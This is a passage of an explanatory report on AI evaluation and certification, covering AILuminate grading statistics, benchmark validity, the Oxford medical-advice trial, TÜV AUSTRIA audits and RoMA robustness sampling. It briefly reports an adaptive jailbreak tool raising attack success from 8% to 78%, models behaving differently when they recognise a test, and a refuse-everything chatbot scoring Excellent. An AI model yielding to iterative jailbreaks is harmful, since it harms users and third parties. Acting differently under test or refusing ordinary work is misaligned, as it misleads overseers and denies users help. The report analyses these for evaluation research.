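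Only the top grade has a fixed threshold. The others move with the reference, so a chatbot can drop a grade without changing. If 2.5% of its replies break the rules and 2% of the reference's do, the ratio is 1.25 and the chatbot is Good. If better small models later lower the reference rate to 1%, the same chatbot drops to Fair. Ghosh and colleagues intend this because it raises the standard over time. But a buyer who sees only the word "Good" can't tell whether the chatbot fails once in 50 prompts or once in 500.

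MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* says that "Good" corresponds to the minimum acceptable level of safety "given the present state of the art". The acceptable level therefore depends on what other developers have achieved rather than on how many harmful replies the public would tolerate. Similarly, a new eye-screening device may take its threshold from an older one.

The 0.1% threshold is also hard to verify. It allows 12 bad replies on 12,000 prompts, but a chatbot would need six or fewer to show with 95% confidence that its true rate on such prompts is below 0.1%, even if the prompts were a random sample and the graders never erred. MLCommons also grades each hazard separately, on 1,000 prompts. Having no bad replies on 1,000 prompts only rules out rates above about 0.3%, so the official test is too small to establish that a chatbot is Excellent on a single hazard such as suicide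 and self-harm.

The graders' mistakes probably matter more. Ghosh and colleagues consider them the largest source of error they have observed. They tuned the graders to let few bad replies through, so the graders also reject many acceptable ones. They add that the graders wrongly reject the reference system's replies too, which substantially reduces the effect on grades.

It doesn't remove the effect, because false alarms add to both scores and so pull the ratio towards 1. Suppose the graders catch every bad reply but also wrongly flag 2% of the acceptable ones. A reference system that really breaks the rules 2% of the time would score 3.96%, and a chatbot that never breaks them would score 2%. The ratio would be 0.505, so the chatbot would be graded only Good despite being flawless. The 2% error rate is invented, but Ghosh and colleagues say that the error band around a result can span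 several grades.

### What a good grade leaves out

MLCommons acknowledges most of the benchmark's limits. It says a good grade indicates that a system is about as risky as the reference or less so, "not that it is risk free". Another limit is that a reply about health passes if it includes a disclaimer, such as a suggestion to see a doctor, and under the rules, graders must not check whether the advice is true. A chatbot would therefore pass if it gave the wrong dose of a common painkiller with a disclaimer, and fail if it gave the right dose without one.

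AILuminate also does not test whether a chatbot is useful. A chatbot that refused every request could be rated Excellent, because AILuminate has no second threshold like the eye-screening trial's minimum specificity. MLCommons believes such chatbots would be rare.

The overall grade can also hide a serious weakness. A chatbot that gave a bad reply to 5% of the self-harm prompts and to none of the others would have 50 bad replies in 12,000, or 0.42%. If the reference system failed 1% of the time on every hazard, the chatbot would be graded Very Good overall but Poor on self-harm. MLCommons publishes both grades, so a careful buyer would notice. But in February 2026, MLCommons (2026) announced a plan for a "risk label" that condenses the results for non-specialists, and a short label could easily omit the self-harm grade, which a mental-health service would need most.

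AILuminate scores also aren't failure rates in use. The test has equal numbers of prompts about weapons, defamation and health, while real users presumably ask about their health far more often than about nerve gas. To turn a score into a failure rate per conversation, someone would have to know how often each kind of request comes up. Ghosh and colleagues include a checklist of ways a benchmark can mislead, one of which is that the test may not match the real-world distribution of the task. The checklist offers three remedies, two of which involve collecting prompts from people using deployed systems. MLCommons had adopted none of the three for version 1.0. It had a fair reason to avoid real conversations, since people who ask a chatbot about suicide or child abuse have a strong claim to privacy.

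Real conversations also last longer than one message, so Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues simulated conversations of several turns in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. They combined 809 measures of how chatbots affect people, from 26 benchmarks, and ran 48,540 conversations with ten models. The models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of cases but avoided the undesirable ones in only 53.1%. The models' ranking changed with the benchmark, the user's age and the weight given to each measure, so which model ranked as "safest" depended partly on the researchers' choices.

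Their grader was also a language model. It agreed with most of the experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, but the study's measure of agreement beyond chance was only 0.667, where 1 would be perfect.

### Whether an outsider could repeat it

AILuminate meets the definition of a verifiable test fairly well in two respects. MLCommons publishes its rules and grade thresholds, and it runs the official test itself instead of relying on developers to report their own scores. But access to the data is limited, since outsiders can't run the official prompts and a developer whose system fails can't see which replies failed. Anyone who doubts a grade can run the practice prompts with a public grader, which MLCommons expects to give broadly similar results, or ask MLCommons to investigate.

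Publishing everything would be worse, because the prompts would soon end up in training data. But MLCommons can't keep the official prompts completely secret, because it has to send them to any company that runs its chatbot on its own servers. It asks companies not to record them, and it keeps spare prompts to swap in and compare the results.

A grade also applies only to the exact configuration tested. MLCommons treats any change that affects how the chatbot works, including new standing instructions, as creating a different system. In the 2024 results, Mistral Large was graded Fair by itself and Good with a filter on its output. A bank that builds its own assistant on a model graded Good, with its own instructions and filters, therefore has an untested system.

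### The effect of wording

People who want the same thing from a chatbot rarely type the same words, and the wording can change the result. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2024) varied only the layout of test questions, such as the spacing and the punctuation between parts. In the most extreme case, Llama 2 13B's accuracy changed by 76 percentage points. That model is now old and small, and newer ones may well be less sensitive to layout. Testers still consider the problem worth measuring. For example, the testing firm Artificial Analysis has a November 2026 decision index that checks whether a model's decision stays the same when someone moves or rewords the options.

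Safety tests face a harder version of this, because some users will keep rewording a request until it works. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, which Ghosh and colleagues summarise, the company PRISM Eval built a tool that rewrites a harmful prompt in response to a model's replies. The prompts' success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Jailbreaks that worked on one model often had little effect on another, so a fixed list could make a chatbot look safe because the list was suited to a different model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models were rated Good or Very Good on AILuminate in normal use, and that every model tested did worse under jailbreak attempts.

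Rewording each of 1,000 prompts ten times would show how consistently the chatbot responds, but it wouldn't produce 10,000 independent trials. The MLCommons checklist includes counting them as independent among the ways a benchmark can mislead. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test.

### What hundreds of benchmarks measure

AILuminate's developers have been more careful than most. They began listing the benchmark's weaknesses while working on version 0.5, when they found risks that could give people a false sense of safety. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) describes the method for assessing other benchmarks that grew out of that list.

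For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues, in a team led from the University of Oxford, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. The review examined *construct validity*, which is whether a test measures the thing it is named after. Around half set out to measure something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without a clear and agreed definition of it. Only 16% used statistical methods to compare models, so in the rest a reader couldn't tell whether a two-point lead was real.

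If one benchmark counts a refusal as harmless and another counts it as unhelpful, the same chatbot can rank at the top of one and near the bottom of the other. Scoring rules can also reward errors. In *How Do You Measure AI?*, published in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Kathy McKeown describes a popular set of news articles paired with reference summaries, some of which aren't faithful to the articles. The usual scoring method rewards a chatbot for producing similar summaries, so it can score higher by making the same kind of mistake.

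One remedy is to use the results to work out what the questions have in common. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) did this for eight safety benchmarks and 192 models, using a statistical method that psychologists apply to human exams. The method estimates how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. Three factors, which the researchers call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained most of the differences between models. For several benchmarks, about ten well-chosen questions were enough to estimate a model's full score.

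The eight benchmarks evidently overlap a lot, which is good news for anyone who pays for testing. The result is also a reason to distrust a single safety grade, because strict refusal and truthfulness are separate factors. A chatbot can be strong on one and weak on the other, and a hospital buying a chatbot couldn't tell which from an average of the two. If a benchmark is a poor measure of safety, ten questions that predict its score will be too.

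### The Oxford trial of medical advice

A benchmark of medical knowledge seems more dependable, because medical questions have right answers. By 2024 chatbots were doing very well on the exams that doctors take. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether people who ask chatbots for medical help benefit from that knowledge.

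The researchers recruited 1,298 people in the United Kingdom and gave them short medical scenarios written by doctors. In one, a young man develops a severe headache after a night out with friends. Participants had to imagine being the patient, choose one of five options, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they thought might be responsible. For each of the ten scenarios, doctors had agreed on the right course of action and a list of relevant conditions.

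The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, most often a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
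| People using the same models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

The control group did just as well as the people with chatbots at choosing what to do, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were about 76% higher.

A model that had the right answer 19 times in 20 on its own led people to it only about one time in three. Some of the loss happened because people often left out symptoms that were in the scenario, as patients do when they don't know which ones matter. But the chatbots still mentioned a relevant condition in very roughly two thirds of the conversations, so much of the loss came later. They tended to offer several possibilities, and people couldn't tell which to believe. Wording also mattered. When two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in similar terms, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

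The 95% figure may overstate the models' diagnostic ability, because a model got credit for naming any condition on the doctors' list, which is easier than settling on a diagnosis. Even without human users, the models were right only 56% of the time about whether a patient should stay at home or go to hospital, a question that matters more to the patient. If the test had used the eye-screening trial's 85% threshold, the models would have failed on that question before anyone recruited a participant.

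Bean, Payne and colleagues then checked whether tests without real users would have revealed the same problem. Exam questions didn't, because the models did well on them in areas where people using the models did badly. Simulated patients, played by a language model, didn't either. They named a relevant condition in about 60% of cases, far more often than real people, and their results poorly predicted where real people would struggle. A language model playing a patient probably describes its symptoms more fully than a worried person does. These results are a reason for caution about ImpactBench and other tests that rely on simulated users.

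GPT-4o, one of the three models in the trial, was rated Good on AILuminate. This doesn't conflict with the trial's result, because AILuminate tested whether the model's replies about health carried a disclaimer, while the Oxford trial tested whether people knew what to do after reading them. The eye-screening trial was closer to the Oxford design because its result included the mistakes of the staff who used the device.

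### Whether newer chatbots would do better

The trial has two weaknesses. The participants weren't ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it better, or panic and describe it worse. All three models also date from 2024, and a patient today would be using a much more capable chatbot.

Better medical knowledge alone can't fix much of the problem, at least for naming conditions, because the older models could already identify nearly all of them. A newer chatbot would have to ask about the symptoms people leave out and then say clearly which possibility is most urgent. Newer models may do this, but we can't tell from the trial whether they do.

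*MentalHospital* (2026) tested 12 language models, 14 medical trainees and 8 experienced clinicians in simulated psychiatric consultations. On five objective measures of competence, the trainees beat the best of the models built for medicine by 27 percentage points on average, and the clinicians beat it by 37. The best language models were rated higher than the clinicians for empathy, diagnostic rigour and choice of treatment, but lower for interviewing, where their top rating was 3.72 compared with 4.25. This fits the Oxford result, where the problems came more from the conversation than from a lack of knowledge. But the Oxford team's experience with simulated patients suggests that consultations with real patients could be harder.

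A new trial would need only 600 people per chatbot to measure a success rate of around one third to within 4 percentage points. The expense comes from having to repeat the trial for each use and each major update, because a result for medical advice doesn't apply to tax advice, and a new version of the model may behave differently in conversation.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) advises evaluators to start from the intended use and test the finished product, with its filters, tools and memory in place, on the requests its users are likely to make. A general chatbot might invent a historical fact, while a shop's customer service chatbot might invent a refund policy, and an agent with access to the accounts might pay the wrong refund. Narrowing the job to one use provides some of what Wang and colleagues say general-purpose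 systems lack, because a refund assistant has a task, a limited range of requests and a policy to check its answers against.

It doesn't supply a threshold. Singapore AISI says no universal threshold exists and offers two substitutes. For failures that nobody should accept, such as leaking a customer's data, developers should fix every case that testing finds and test again until none remain. This is sensible, but passing the cases that failed before shows only that those cases are fixed. Testers need new cases to estimate how often the system leaks data.

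For other failures, evaluators can set a threshold by comparing the system with an earlier version, a similar product or a person doing the same job. A chatbot that gives medical advice, for example, should help people more than the search engine they already use, but none of the three models did better than the Oxford control group.

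## TÜV AUSTRIA's audit: a defined domain, a minimum performance and fresh test data

TÜV AUSTRIA, an Austrian inspection company, has developed an audit for AI systems that have one well-defined job, unlike general-purpose chatbots. It began the work in 2019 with the Institute for Machine Learning at Johannes Kepler University Linz, and in 2021 it presented its first audit catalogue, a list of requirements that developers have to meet. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune et al., 2025) describes the catalogue's second edition.

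The catalogue covers software security, ethics and data protection, but its core is *functional trustworthiness*, a principle from the position paper *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms, 2023). The paper criticises the draft of the EU's AI Act for not requiring this. To meet the principle, a developer needs a domain of use defined precisely enough to draw random cases from, minimum performance requirements based on the risks, and a statistical test on cases not used in development.

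Nessler and colleagues compare a machine-learning system to a knife that has learned to cut from apples, broccoli and ripe watermelons. In use, it can't cut one variety of apple, squashes crooked cucumbers and mostly fails outside the kitchen. The stated purpose, "cutting vegetables", didn't indicate any of these limits. They would rather ask how often the knife fails while somebody prepares a meal in a private household in Europe. The failure rate in a restaurant could be quite different.

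### A domain that someone can sample from

The white paper's main example is a system that looks for scratches in the paint of metal parts. The parts come from one model of machine, which runs at several sites in Austria. The domain definition describes this use and sets technical requirements, such as the sizes and colours of the parts and the resolution of the photographs. A factory can use this definition to check whether the detector suits its own machine.

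The definition also has to specify how to draw test cases. Suppose 80% of the parts are blue and 20% are red. If a tester picks parts at random from production, the detector could reach 80% accuracy by judging every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly. If the tester picks equal numbers of each colour, a detector with 80% accuracy must judge at least 60% of the red parts correctly.

But the equal sample doesn't represent what the factory makes, so, as with the pictures of cats and dogs, the tester has to report each colour separately and weight the results by the actual mix. Another factory that paints half its parts red can then calculate its own expected accuracy from the same two results. Equal sampling also saves work, because to get 200 red parts, a tester needs about 1,000 randomly chosen parts but only 400 in an equal sample.

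### Where the minimum comes from

Under the scheme, developers set their minimum requirements before development starts. They begin with the business case and any legal obligations, then refine the requirements with a risk analysis. Nessler and colleagues point out that this reverses the usual order in engineering, where engineers work out the risk from a given likelihood of failure. Here the developer decides how much risk is acceptable and derives the failure rate the model has to achieve.

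For example, suppose a factory makes 100,000 parts a year, 2,000 of them scratched, and its customers will accept 100 scratched parts. The detector then has to catch at least 95% of the scratched parts. If the staff have time to recheck about 1,000 good parts, it may wrongly flag about 1% of the good parts. As with eye screening, overall accuracy would be a poor measure, but TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors have met developers who relied on it alone.

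Requirements can also cover discrimination, and then the developer may have to choose between definitions of fairness. Suppose 80% of loan applicants in one group would repay, and 60% in another. A system that predicted repayment perfectly would approve the two groups at different rates. It would fail a requirement for equal approval rates but meet a requirement to treat applicants who would repay the same way in either group.

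The scheme derives a threshold from a tolerable level of harm, but it doesn't set that level. Schweighofer and colleagues write that the strictness of the statistical test should depend on how much remaining risk the developers are willing to bear. This is reasonable for scratched paint, where customers can negotiate or buy elsewhere. It works less well for a medical device, because the patient bears the risk of a missed disease. An auditor can check that a threshold follows from the risk analysis, but products of the same kind could still be certified against different thresholds, as with FDA clearance.

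### Why 94% can fail a 90% requirement

Suppose the detector has to be right at least 90% of the time, and it judges 94 of 100 test parts correctly. It doesn't pass, because a detector with a true accuracy of exactly 90% would score 94 or more in 11.7% of such tests by luck, and the usual limit is 5%. If the detector judges 188 of 200 parts correctly, its score is still 94%, but the probability of doing that well by luck falls to 3.2%, so it passes.

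It passes with nothing to spare, since 187 would have been too few. A developer with a good detector therefore has a reason to pay for a larger test:

| Parts tested | Correct answers needed | Chance that a detector with a true accuracy of 94% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96 | 28% |
| 200 | 188 | 58% |
| 400 | 371 | 87% |

A test on 100 parts would usually fail a detector that comfortably meets the requirement, so Schweighofer and colleagues treat only a pass as meaningful. They list test sets too small to support a confident conclusion among the mistakes made in past audits.

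### Many requirements and many versions

A real system has more than one requirement, and each test gives it another chance to pass by luck. If a system falls just short of 10 unrelated requirements, the chance that it passes at least one of the tests is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% limit by the number of tests, so the limit for each of the 10 is 0.5%. Even with two requirements, 188 correct out of 200 would no longer be enough, because 3.2% is above the new limit of 2.5%. With 10 requirements, the detector in the table would need roughly 700 parts instead of 400 to have the same chance of passing each test.

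The correction matters if the developer advertises every requirement that the system passed, but it is stricter than necessary for a certificate that requires passing all of them. A detector that is bad at red parts has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for red parts, and therefore at most a 5% chance of getting the certificate, however many other tests there are.

Repeated attempts are more dangerous, because a developer whose model fails can retrain it and try again. If accuracy stays at 90%, the chance that at least one of 20 versions passes is about 64%, even with fresh parts for every test. The same problem arises when a developer updates a certified model, because the old test results apply only to the old version.

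Schweighofer and colleagues propose two ways to keep the overall risk at 5%. In *fixed sequence testing*, every version gets the full 5% limit, but after one failure no later version can pass. In the *fallback procedure*, later versions can still pass after a failure. The developer divides the 5% among the planned versions in advance, for example 1% for each of five. If a version passes, its limit is added to the next one's, so the second version gets 2% if the first passes. If a version fails, the next gets only its own 1%.

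If a 5% risk of wrongly passing a version is divided equally among a year of weekly software updates, each version gets about 0.1%. The first version would then need 692 trials without a failure, instead of 299, to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100, and every later version would need a new sample. TÜV AUSTRIA's timetable suits products that are updated less often. According to TÜV AUSTRIA's *Solution*, the company does a monitoring audit every year and recertifies the system after three years.

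### Test data that the developers have already used

All these calculations assume that the test cases are new to the model. *Data leakage* occurs when the model gets information in training that it shouldn't have, such as information about the test cases, and so looks better than it is.

In a well-known case, a 2017 model looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays. Its developers had 112,120 images of 30,805 patients and randomly put 80% of the images into the training set and the rest into the validation set. A patient with four X-rays had a 59% chance of appearing in both sets. The model memorised features of individual patients, which helped it classify their other images. When the developers later kept each patient's images together, its performance dropped.

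Leakage can also come from how people collect data. Schweighofer and colleagues imagine a program that identifies birds by their calls, with recordings of each species from a different source. If one source compresses its files and another doesn't, the program may learn to recognise the file format. It would then do very well on test recordings from the same sources and badly in a forest. Epic's first sepsis model had a related weakness in its use of antibiotic orders.

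TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors have found several versions of this mistake. Some developers put frames from the same video into both the training and the test data. Others adjusted or selected data using the whole collection before setting the test cases aside. Some built systems for all of Europe but trained and tested them only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Others imitated difficult conditions with image filters instead of photographing them. Schweighofer and colleagues don't say how common each mistake was, so the list is more useful as a checklist than as evidence about the industry.

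Nessler and colleagues conclude that nobody should certify systems with a fixed test set, however carefully chosen. They want testers to draw the cases at random after training has finished. Once a certificate depends on a fixed set, developers have a commercial reason to learn its contents, and nobody can rule out that some of it has reached the training process. These problems are a strong argument against a permanent test suite for even one kind of product. Keeping the cases secret, as MLCommons does, reduces the problem, but a developer who submits many versions still learns something from each grade.

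### What the scheme can't settle

People may read a written domain definition differently. To settle its meaning, Schweighofer and colleagues use the "average informed user", an idea they take from law, where the meaning of a product label can depend on how an average consumer would understand it. The true domain is then what reasonably informed readers commonly understand the definition to cover.

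That may work for obvious cases, but auditors could still disagree about something that decides the result. Suppose a quarter of the parts have grease on them, and the definition doesn't mention grease. The detector is right on 95% of clean parts and 70% of greasy ones. An auditor who leaves out greasy parts would measure 95% accuracy, while one who includes them would measure just under 89%. If the requirement is 90%, the detector would pass only the first auditor's test.

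Rare failures are hard to test for even when everybody agrees on the domain. If the detector may miss only 1 scratch in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 scratched parts without a miss. The factory in the earlier example would take 15 years to produce them. Nessler and colleagues accept that large samples are often unavoidable, but they allow testers to draw more cases from critical situations or use some synthetic ones if they can justify this mathematically. Scratching parts on purpose would be quicker, but the detector might detect deliberate scratches more easily than accidental ones.

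The domain can also change after the test. As long as the correct answer for each photograph stays the same, accuracy can't fall by more than the *total variation distance* between the old and new inputs. This is the largest difference in how often any group of inputs appears before and after the change. If the factory starts painting 10% of its parts green, the distance is 0.1. A detector with 94% accuracy would fall to about 85% if it got every green part wrong. The bound is reassuring for small changes, but the distance is hard to measure for inputs as complicated as photographs. The scheme therefore asks developers to watch for changes and to check accuracy on newly labelled cases when they find one. Developers must also list the kinds of unsuitable input they expect and test whether the system detects them.

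A general-purpose chatbot fails the first requirement, because nobody can describe how to draw a random case from everything people might ask. TÜV AUSTRIA limits certification to supervised learning, in which developers train a model on inputs with known answers. Schweighofer and colleagues leave general models without a specific intended use to future work. The scheme's use so far fits these limits. In July 2026, TÜV AUSTRIA and TRUSTIFAI, its joint venture with the university and a software research centre, announced that they had inspected a system that measures how sediment wears down hydropower turbines (APA-OTS, *TRUSTIFAI und TÜV AUSTRIA schließen erfolgreiche KI-Inspektion für Global Hydro ab*, 2026).

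Companies can already buy certification under the scheme, according to the APA-OTS press release *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026). But as of the 2025 white paper, the scheme was not accredited and did not count as the official assessment that the AI Act requires for some systems. The certificate stated that a system met TÜV AUSTRIA's own catalogue. The company also sells advice from the earliest stage of a project and prepares clients for its own certification, according to a TÜV AUSTRIA press release (2025). That could well improve the products, but it gives the company an interest in its clients passing.

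### Writing the domain as a probability model

In September 2026, Wiesbrock proposed a more exact way to define a domain, using railways as the example. The modeller lists the things that can occur, sorts their properties into classes and gives each class a frequency. In the example, the classes include urban, regional, freight and high-speed lines, with 10% of lines urban and 40% freight. Wiesbrock calls the result a *probabilistically extended ontology*.

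Knowing how often each property occurs isn't enough, because properties can occur together more or less often than chance would suggest. Suppose 20% of the metal parts are red, 10% of the photographs are dim, and the detector fails only on red parts in dim light. It fails on 2% of parts if colour and light are unrelated, but on 10% if every dim photograph shows a red part. A domain definition that only lists the permitted colours and lighting fits both cases.

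In a conventional model, the modeller has to enter a probability for every combination, which soon becomes unmanageable. Wiesbrock instead asks for the separate frequencies and a simple rule for how they are related, such as "faster lines have straighter track", and an algorithm calculates the probability of each combination. To produce a test case, the program draws a class for each property and then an exact value within it, so a "fast" train might travel at 87 km/h. A simulator can turn the result into images for the system under test.

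This would help with the greasy parts. Two auditors would have to write down how common grease is, and they could settle a disagreement by counting parts in the factory. If the frequencies changed later, they could reweight the old results instead of starting again, although the statistical certainty would change too.

The model includes grease only if someone thinks of it. Anything people leave out has a probability of zero, so no number of test cases will include it. Wiesbrock says to keep dividing the classes until the system is about equally likely to fail on any case within a class, but concedes that this is hardly possible to do systematically with realistic resources. Testers would also need some idea of where the system fails before they test it. A person listing the properties of birdsong recordings would probably think of species, distance and wind, but not file compression.

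The railway model is also still a demonstration. For simplicity, it uses equal probabilities in many places, and it ignores that drivers slow down when approaching a crossing. Wiesbrock reports that in earlier experiments even rough models did better than tests that simply covered combinations of properties, but an in-depth trial on a real AI system has yet to be done.

The scratch detector hardly needs such a model, since a tester can take real parts from the production line. The model is more useful for a train that hasn't run yet, because there is nothing to sample from, but the result then also depends on how realistic the simulator is. For a general-purpose chatbot, somebody would have to list what kinds of things people ask and how often. A shop with a refund assistant could instead draw real requests from its own records.

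## The Hebrew University proposal: a failure rate fixed by a regulator and checked by sampling

TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors check that a threshold follows from the developer's risk analysis, but the developer still decides how much harm is acceptable. In April 2026, Levy and Perl, who work in computer science and law at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, proposed giving that decision to a public authority.

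The proposed procedure has two stages. First, the regulator publishes an acceptable failure probability, $\delta$, and a range of input variations, $\varepsilon$, within which the system has to keep working. For a car's camera, the range might cover a certain amount of sun glare and some scratches on the lens. Then a tester runs the system on random variations within that range and calculates an upper bound on its failure rate. The system gets a certificate only if the bound is no higher than $\delta$. After a significant update, the tester samples again and compares the new bound with the same $\delta$.

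Levy and Perl compare $\delta$ to a speed limit. Some people die even when everyone obeys the limit, and a government cannot use an engineering calculation to decide how many deaths to accept in exchange for faster journeys. They want authorities to make the same kind of decision openly for AI, because laws such as the EU's AI Act require robustness without setting a number.

Perl had earlier been more pessimistic about testing. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025), which Perl co-wrote, argued that no benchmark of any size can show how a deep-learning model will behave in future. Crash tests work because physics links one crash to another, so a car that withstands a crash at 50 km/h should withstand one at 30. Nothing similar links a chatbot's answers. In the paper's example, a talking toy could pass a safety test by refusing requests that contain the word "help",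 because every dangerous request on the list happens to contain it. The toy might then answer a request for bomb-making instructions that doesn't contain the word. This is a good argument against a hand-picked list, but it is weaker against random sampling from real use, which can bound a failure rate even if nobody knows why the system fails.

### How RoMA scores one photograph

For the second stage, Levy and Perl use a sampling tool called RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment). Levy and Katz (2021) demonstrated it on a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories, such as cats and trucks. The network gives each category a confidence score and picks the category with the highest score.

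RoMA takes one photograph and makes many copies with small random changes to the pixels. For each copy, it records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong category. If the network is 50% confident that a cat is a cat and 40% confident that it is a dog, RoMA records 40%. A copy counts as a failure only if this number exceeds a cut-off (60% in the worked example). Levy and Katz ignore less confident mistakes because they expect a safety-critical system to warn its operator when its confidence is low.

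In that example, the recorded scores for 10,000 copies had an average of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. They also passed a statistical test for a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The cut-off was therefore

$$z = \frac{0.6 - 0.499}{0.059} \approx 1.7$$

standard deviations above the average, and about 4% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. RoMA concludes that about 4% of such changes cause a confident mistake, which makes the photograph's robustness score about 96%.

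A tester could find a 4% failure rate without a curve, by counting the 400 or so failures among the 10,000 copies. The curve is meant for rare failures. If the cut-off were six standard deviations above the average, RoMA would report a failure rate of 1 in a billion from a sample with no failures in it.

The scores followed a bell curve for only 1,282 of the 10,000 photographs that Levy and Katz tried. For the others, RoMA uses the *Box-Cox transformation*, which replaces each score $x$ with $(x^\lambda - 1)/\lambda$. Software chooses a value of $\lambda$ that should make the scores more bell-shaped, and RoMA applies the same transformation to the cut-off. If the new scores still don't follow a bell curve, RoMA gives no result. It completed 82% of its runs in one experiment and 90% in another. When a run fails, Levy and Katz suggest making more copies or trying a different photograph. Switching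 photographs seems risky, because the ones whose scores don't fit the curve may be the ones on which the network behaves strangely.

### From one photograph to a whole category

A second tool, *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023), extends the method to a whole category. It draws photographs from the category at random, discards any that the network gets wrong, runs RoMA on the rest and averages the scores. In a trial with 100 photographs per category, the averages ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for airplanes. The airplane test concentrated on a single model, the Airbus A320-200, so its score covers a much narrower range of airplanes than the category's name suggests.

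Separate scores are useful because some mistakes matter more than others. Levy and Katz suggest that a system for reading road signs might need a higher score for stop signs than for parking signs.

The average over 100 photographs may differ from the average over the whole category. To limit this error, gRoMA uses *Hoeffding's inequality*. For $n$ independent scores between 0 and 1, the probability that the sample average is too high by more than $t$ is at most

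$$e^{-2nt^2}$$

With 100 photographs and a margin of 5 percentage points, this comes to 61%, which is useless as a guarantee. Levy and colleagues reported less than 0.16% for every category because they assumed that scores stay within five standard deviations of their average, instead of letting them range from 0 to 1.

But the inequality requires limits that the scores can never cross, and five standard deviations provides one only if the scores roughly follow a bell curve. In the earlier experiment by Levy and Katz, robustness scores for cats averaged 97.1% with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. A bell curve with those values would put more than a third of the photographs above 100%, which is impossible. Without assuming a bell curve, a tester needs 921 photographs to get the same margin with 99% confidence.

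### Two checks against exact answers

Levy and Perl cite two checks of RoMA's accuracy, both from *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025). The first compared RoMA with Exact Count, a method from *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023). Exact Count keeps halving the range of inputs until a proof tool can show each piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, then adds up the unsafe pieces. It finished within 24 hours on six small artificial networks, and RoMA's estimates were within 1 percentage point of its results on all six.

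Levy and Perl describe this as a result for small networks such as ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, but Exact Count ran out of time on all five ACAS Xu networks in the experiment, so there was no exact answer to compare with RoMA's. Such a comparison now looks possible for some of these networks. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) reports that a newer method can calculate exact failure rates for three ACAS Xu networks, though it needs at least four hours.

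The six artificial networks also had high failure rates, from 10.6% to 95.4%. For the network with the lowest rate, RoMA estimated 9.6% instead of 10.6%. That is a respectable estimate, but its error of 1 percentage point is 10 million times as large as a failure rate of 1 in a billion.

The second check used two versions of a language model that labels sentences as positive or negative. Levy and colleagues introduced typing errors by replacing single characters. From a sample of 500 sentences, they estimated that the two versions kept the right label 94.44% and 93.94% of the time. They then tried every replacement in all 1,821 sentences and got 94.61% and 93.84%, so the estimates were off by at most 0.17 percentage points.

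The confidence scores in this check failed the bell-curve test even after rescaling, and Levy and Perl take the close match as a sign that the method can work anyway. But roughly 1 typing error in 17 changed the label. Ordinary counting would also have come close with failures that common, so the match is not evidence that the method can estimate rare ones.

Levy and Perl accept that a certificate can't rest on scores that fail the test. One of their remedies is to change $\varepsilon$ to a similar range in which the scores do fit, for example by swapping in words with similar meanings instead of making typing errors. With similar words, the scores fitted a bell curve for 82% of sentences with one version of the model and 75% with the other. But the system's users will still make typing errors, and if the tester can change $\varepsilon$ after seeing the results, the authority hasn't really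 fixed its value. The other remedy is to try every possible input, which works only when there are few of them.

### The emergency brake and its risk budget

To show how a certificate might work, Levy and Perl use a car's automatic emergency brake, which has to recognise pedestrians in camera images. They borrow $\delta$ from aviation, at 1 failure in a billion operating hours, and divide it among the conditions that could cause a failure:

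$$\omega_1 P_1 + \omega_2 P_2 + \omega_3 P_3 \le \delta$$

Each $P$ is the failure rate in one condition, and each $\omega$ is a weight for how often the car meets that condition. Levy and Perl call this a *risk budget*. Their three conditions are electronic noise from an ageing sensor, which is always present, glare from the sun or headlights, and scratches on the lens. They give no figures for the last two weights, so the ones below are invented:

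| Condition | Share of driving hours | Failures allowed per billion hours in that condition | Failures per billion hours of all driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Glare | 10% | 3 | 0.3 |
| Scratched lens | 1% | 20 | 0.2 |
| Total | | | 1.0 |

The budget gives developers a target for each condition and allows more failures in rare conditions. But a car that drives into a low sun with a scratched lens has all three problems at once. Testing each problem separately doesn't cover the combination, so the budget would need another row for it.

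The target is also extremely strict. At 25 miles an hour, American drivers average about one death in 3.7 million hours. One failure in a billion hours is a rate roughly 270 times lower, even though a brake can fail to stop for a pedestrian without anyone dying. Levy and Perl argue that the public should debate such thresholds, but their example takes one from aviation, where it rests partly on an arbitrary assumption about how many ways an aircraft can fail.

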